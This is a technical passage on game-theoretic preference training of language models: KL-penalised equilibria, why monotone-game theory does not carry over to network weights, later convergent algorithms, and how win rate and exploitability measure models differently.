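The payoff is linear in each model's distribution, so the game is bilinear and its operator is monotone. At a symmetric equilibrium, no other model is preferred to the trained one more than half the time.

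In practice each model's objective also includes a penalty of β times its KL divergence from the model before training. The penalised equilibrium is unique, but it can differ from the equilibrium without the penalty. Since all the preference probabilities lie between 0 and 1, the penalised equilibrium can change the ratio of two responses' probabilities by at most a factor of e^(1/β), which is about 22,000 for β = 0.1. If a good response is a million times less likely than a bad one before training, it will still be at least 45 times less likely afterwards, even if everyone prefers it.

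The game is not convex-concave in the networks' weights. A language model produces a response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so the probability of the whole response is a product of conditional probabilities. Such products made the two-round bluffing game nonconvex even without neural networks.

The theorems on hidden monotone games do not close this gap, because they require that a player can move its strategy in any direction by adjusting the weights. A language model cannot do this. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible responses of 100 tokens, so the distribution over responses has far more dimensions than any network has weights.

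Later work used methods from the theory of monotone games. In 2024 Mingzhi Wang and coauthors adapted magnetic mirror descent to preference training, and in 2025 Runlong Zhou, Maryam Fazel and Simon Du did the same with the extragradient method. Zhou and coauthors prove that the last iterate converges geometrically to the penalised equilibrium if the algorithm can update the whole distribution over responses. In their experiments with language models, they report win rates against models trained by other methods.

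Win rate against a baseline can rank models in the opposite order from exploitability. Suppose people prefer response A to B, B to C, and C to A, each with probability 0.7. The equilibrium model gives each response a third of the time. Against a baseline that always answers B, a model that always answers A wins 70% of comparisons, while the equilibrium model wins only 50%. But a model that always answers C would beat the one that always answers A 70% of the time, and no model beats the equilibrium model more than half the time. When preferences contain no cycles, the two measures agree more closely, but then a single score per response may be enough.

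### Practical success and worst-case hardness

The hardness theorems for min-max problems concern the worst case, and many of the problems in these experiments have structure that the hard instances lack. For example, two-player zero-sum board and card games are bilinear in the sequence form, and Stratego is hard mainly because its game tree is large. The objective is generally not bilinear in the networks' weights, but the underlying structure may still help training.

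The experiments can also succeed without reaching an approximate stationary point. A Stratego program only has to beat its opponents, and an image generator only has to produce good pictures when training stops, whether or not its networks have converged. Good pictures are therefore not evidence that the networks reached a stationary point.

Exploitability would be better evidence, but researchers have exact values only for games small enough for a program to examine completely. Rudolph and colleagues could also approximate the equilibria of their five games with a version of CFR, without neural networks. For larger games, the practical option is to train an opponent against the finished player, as Sokota and colleagues did for magnetic mirror descent. This test can prove that the player has a weakness, but it can't rule one out.
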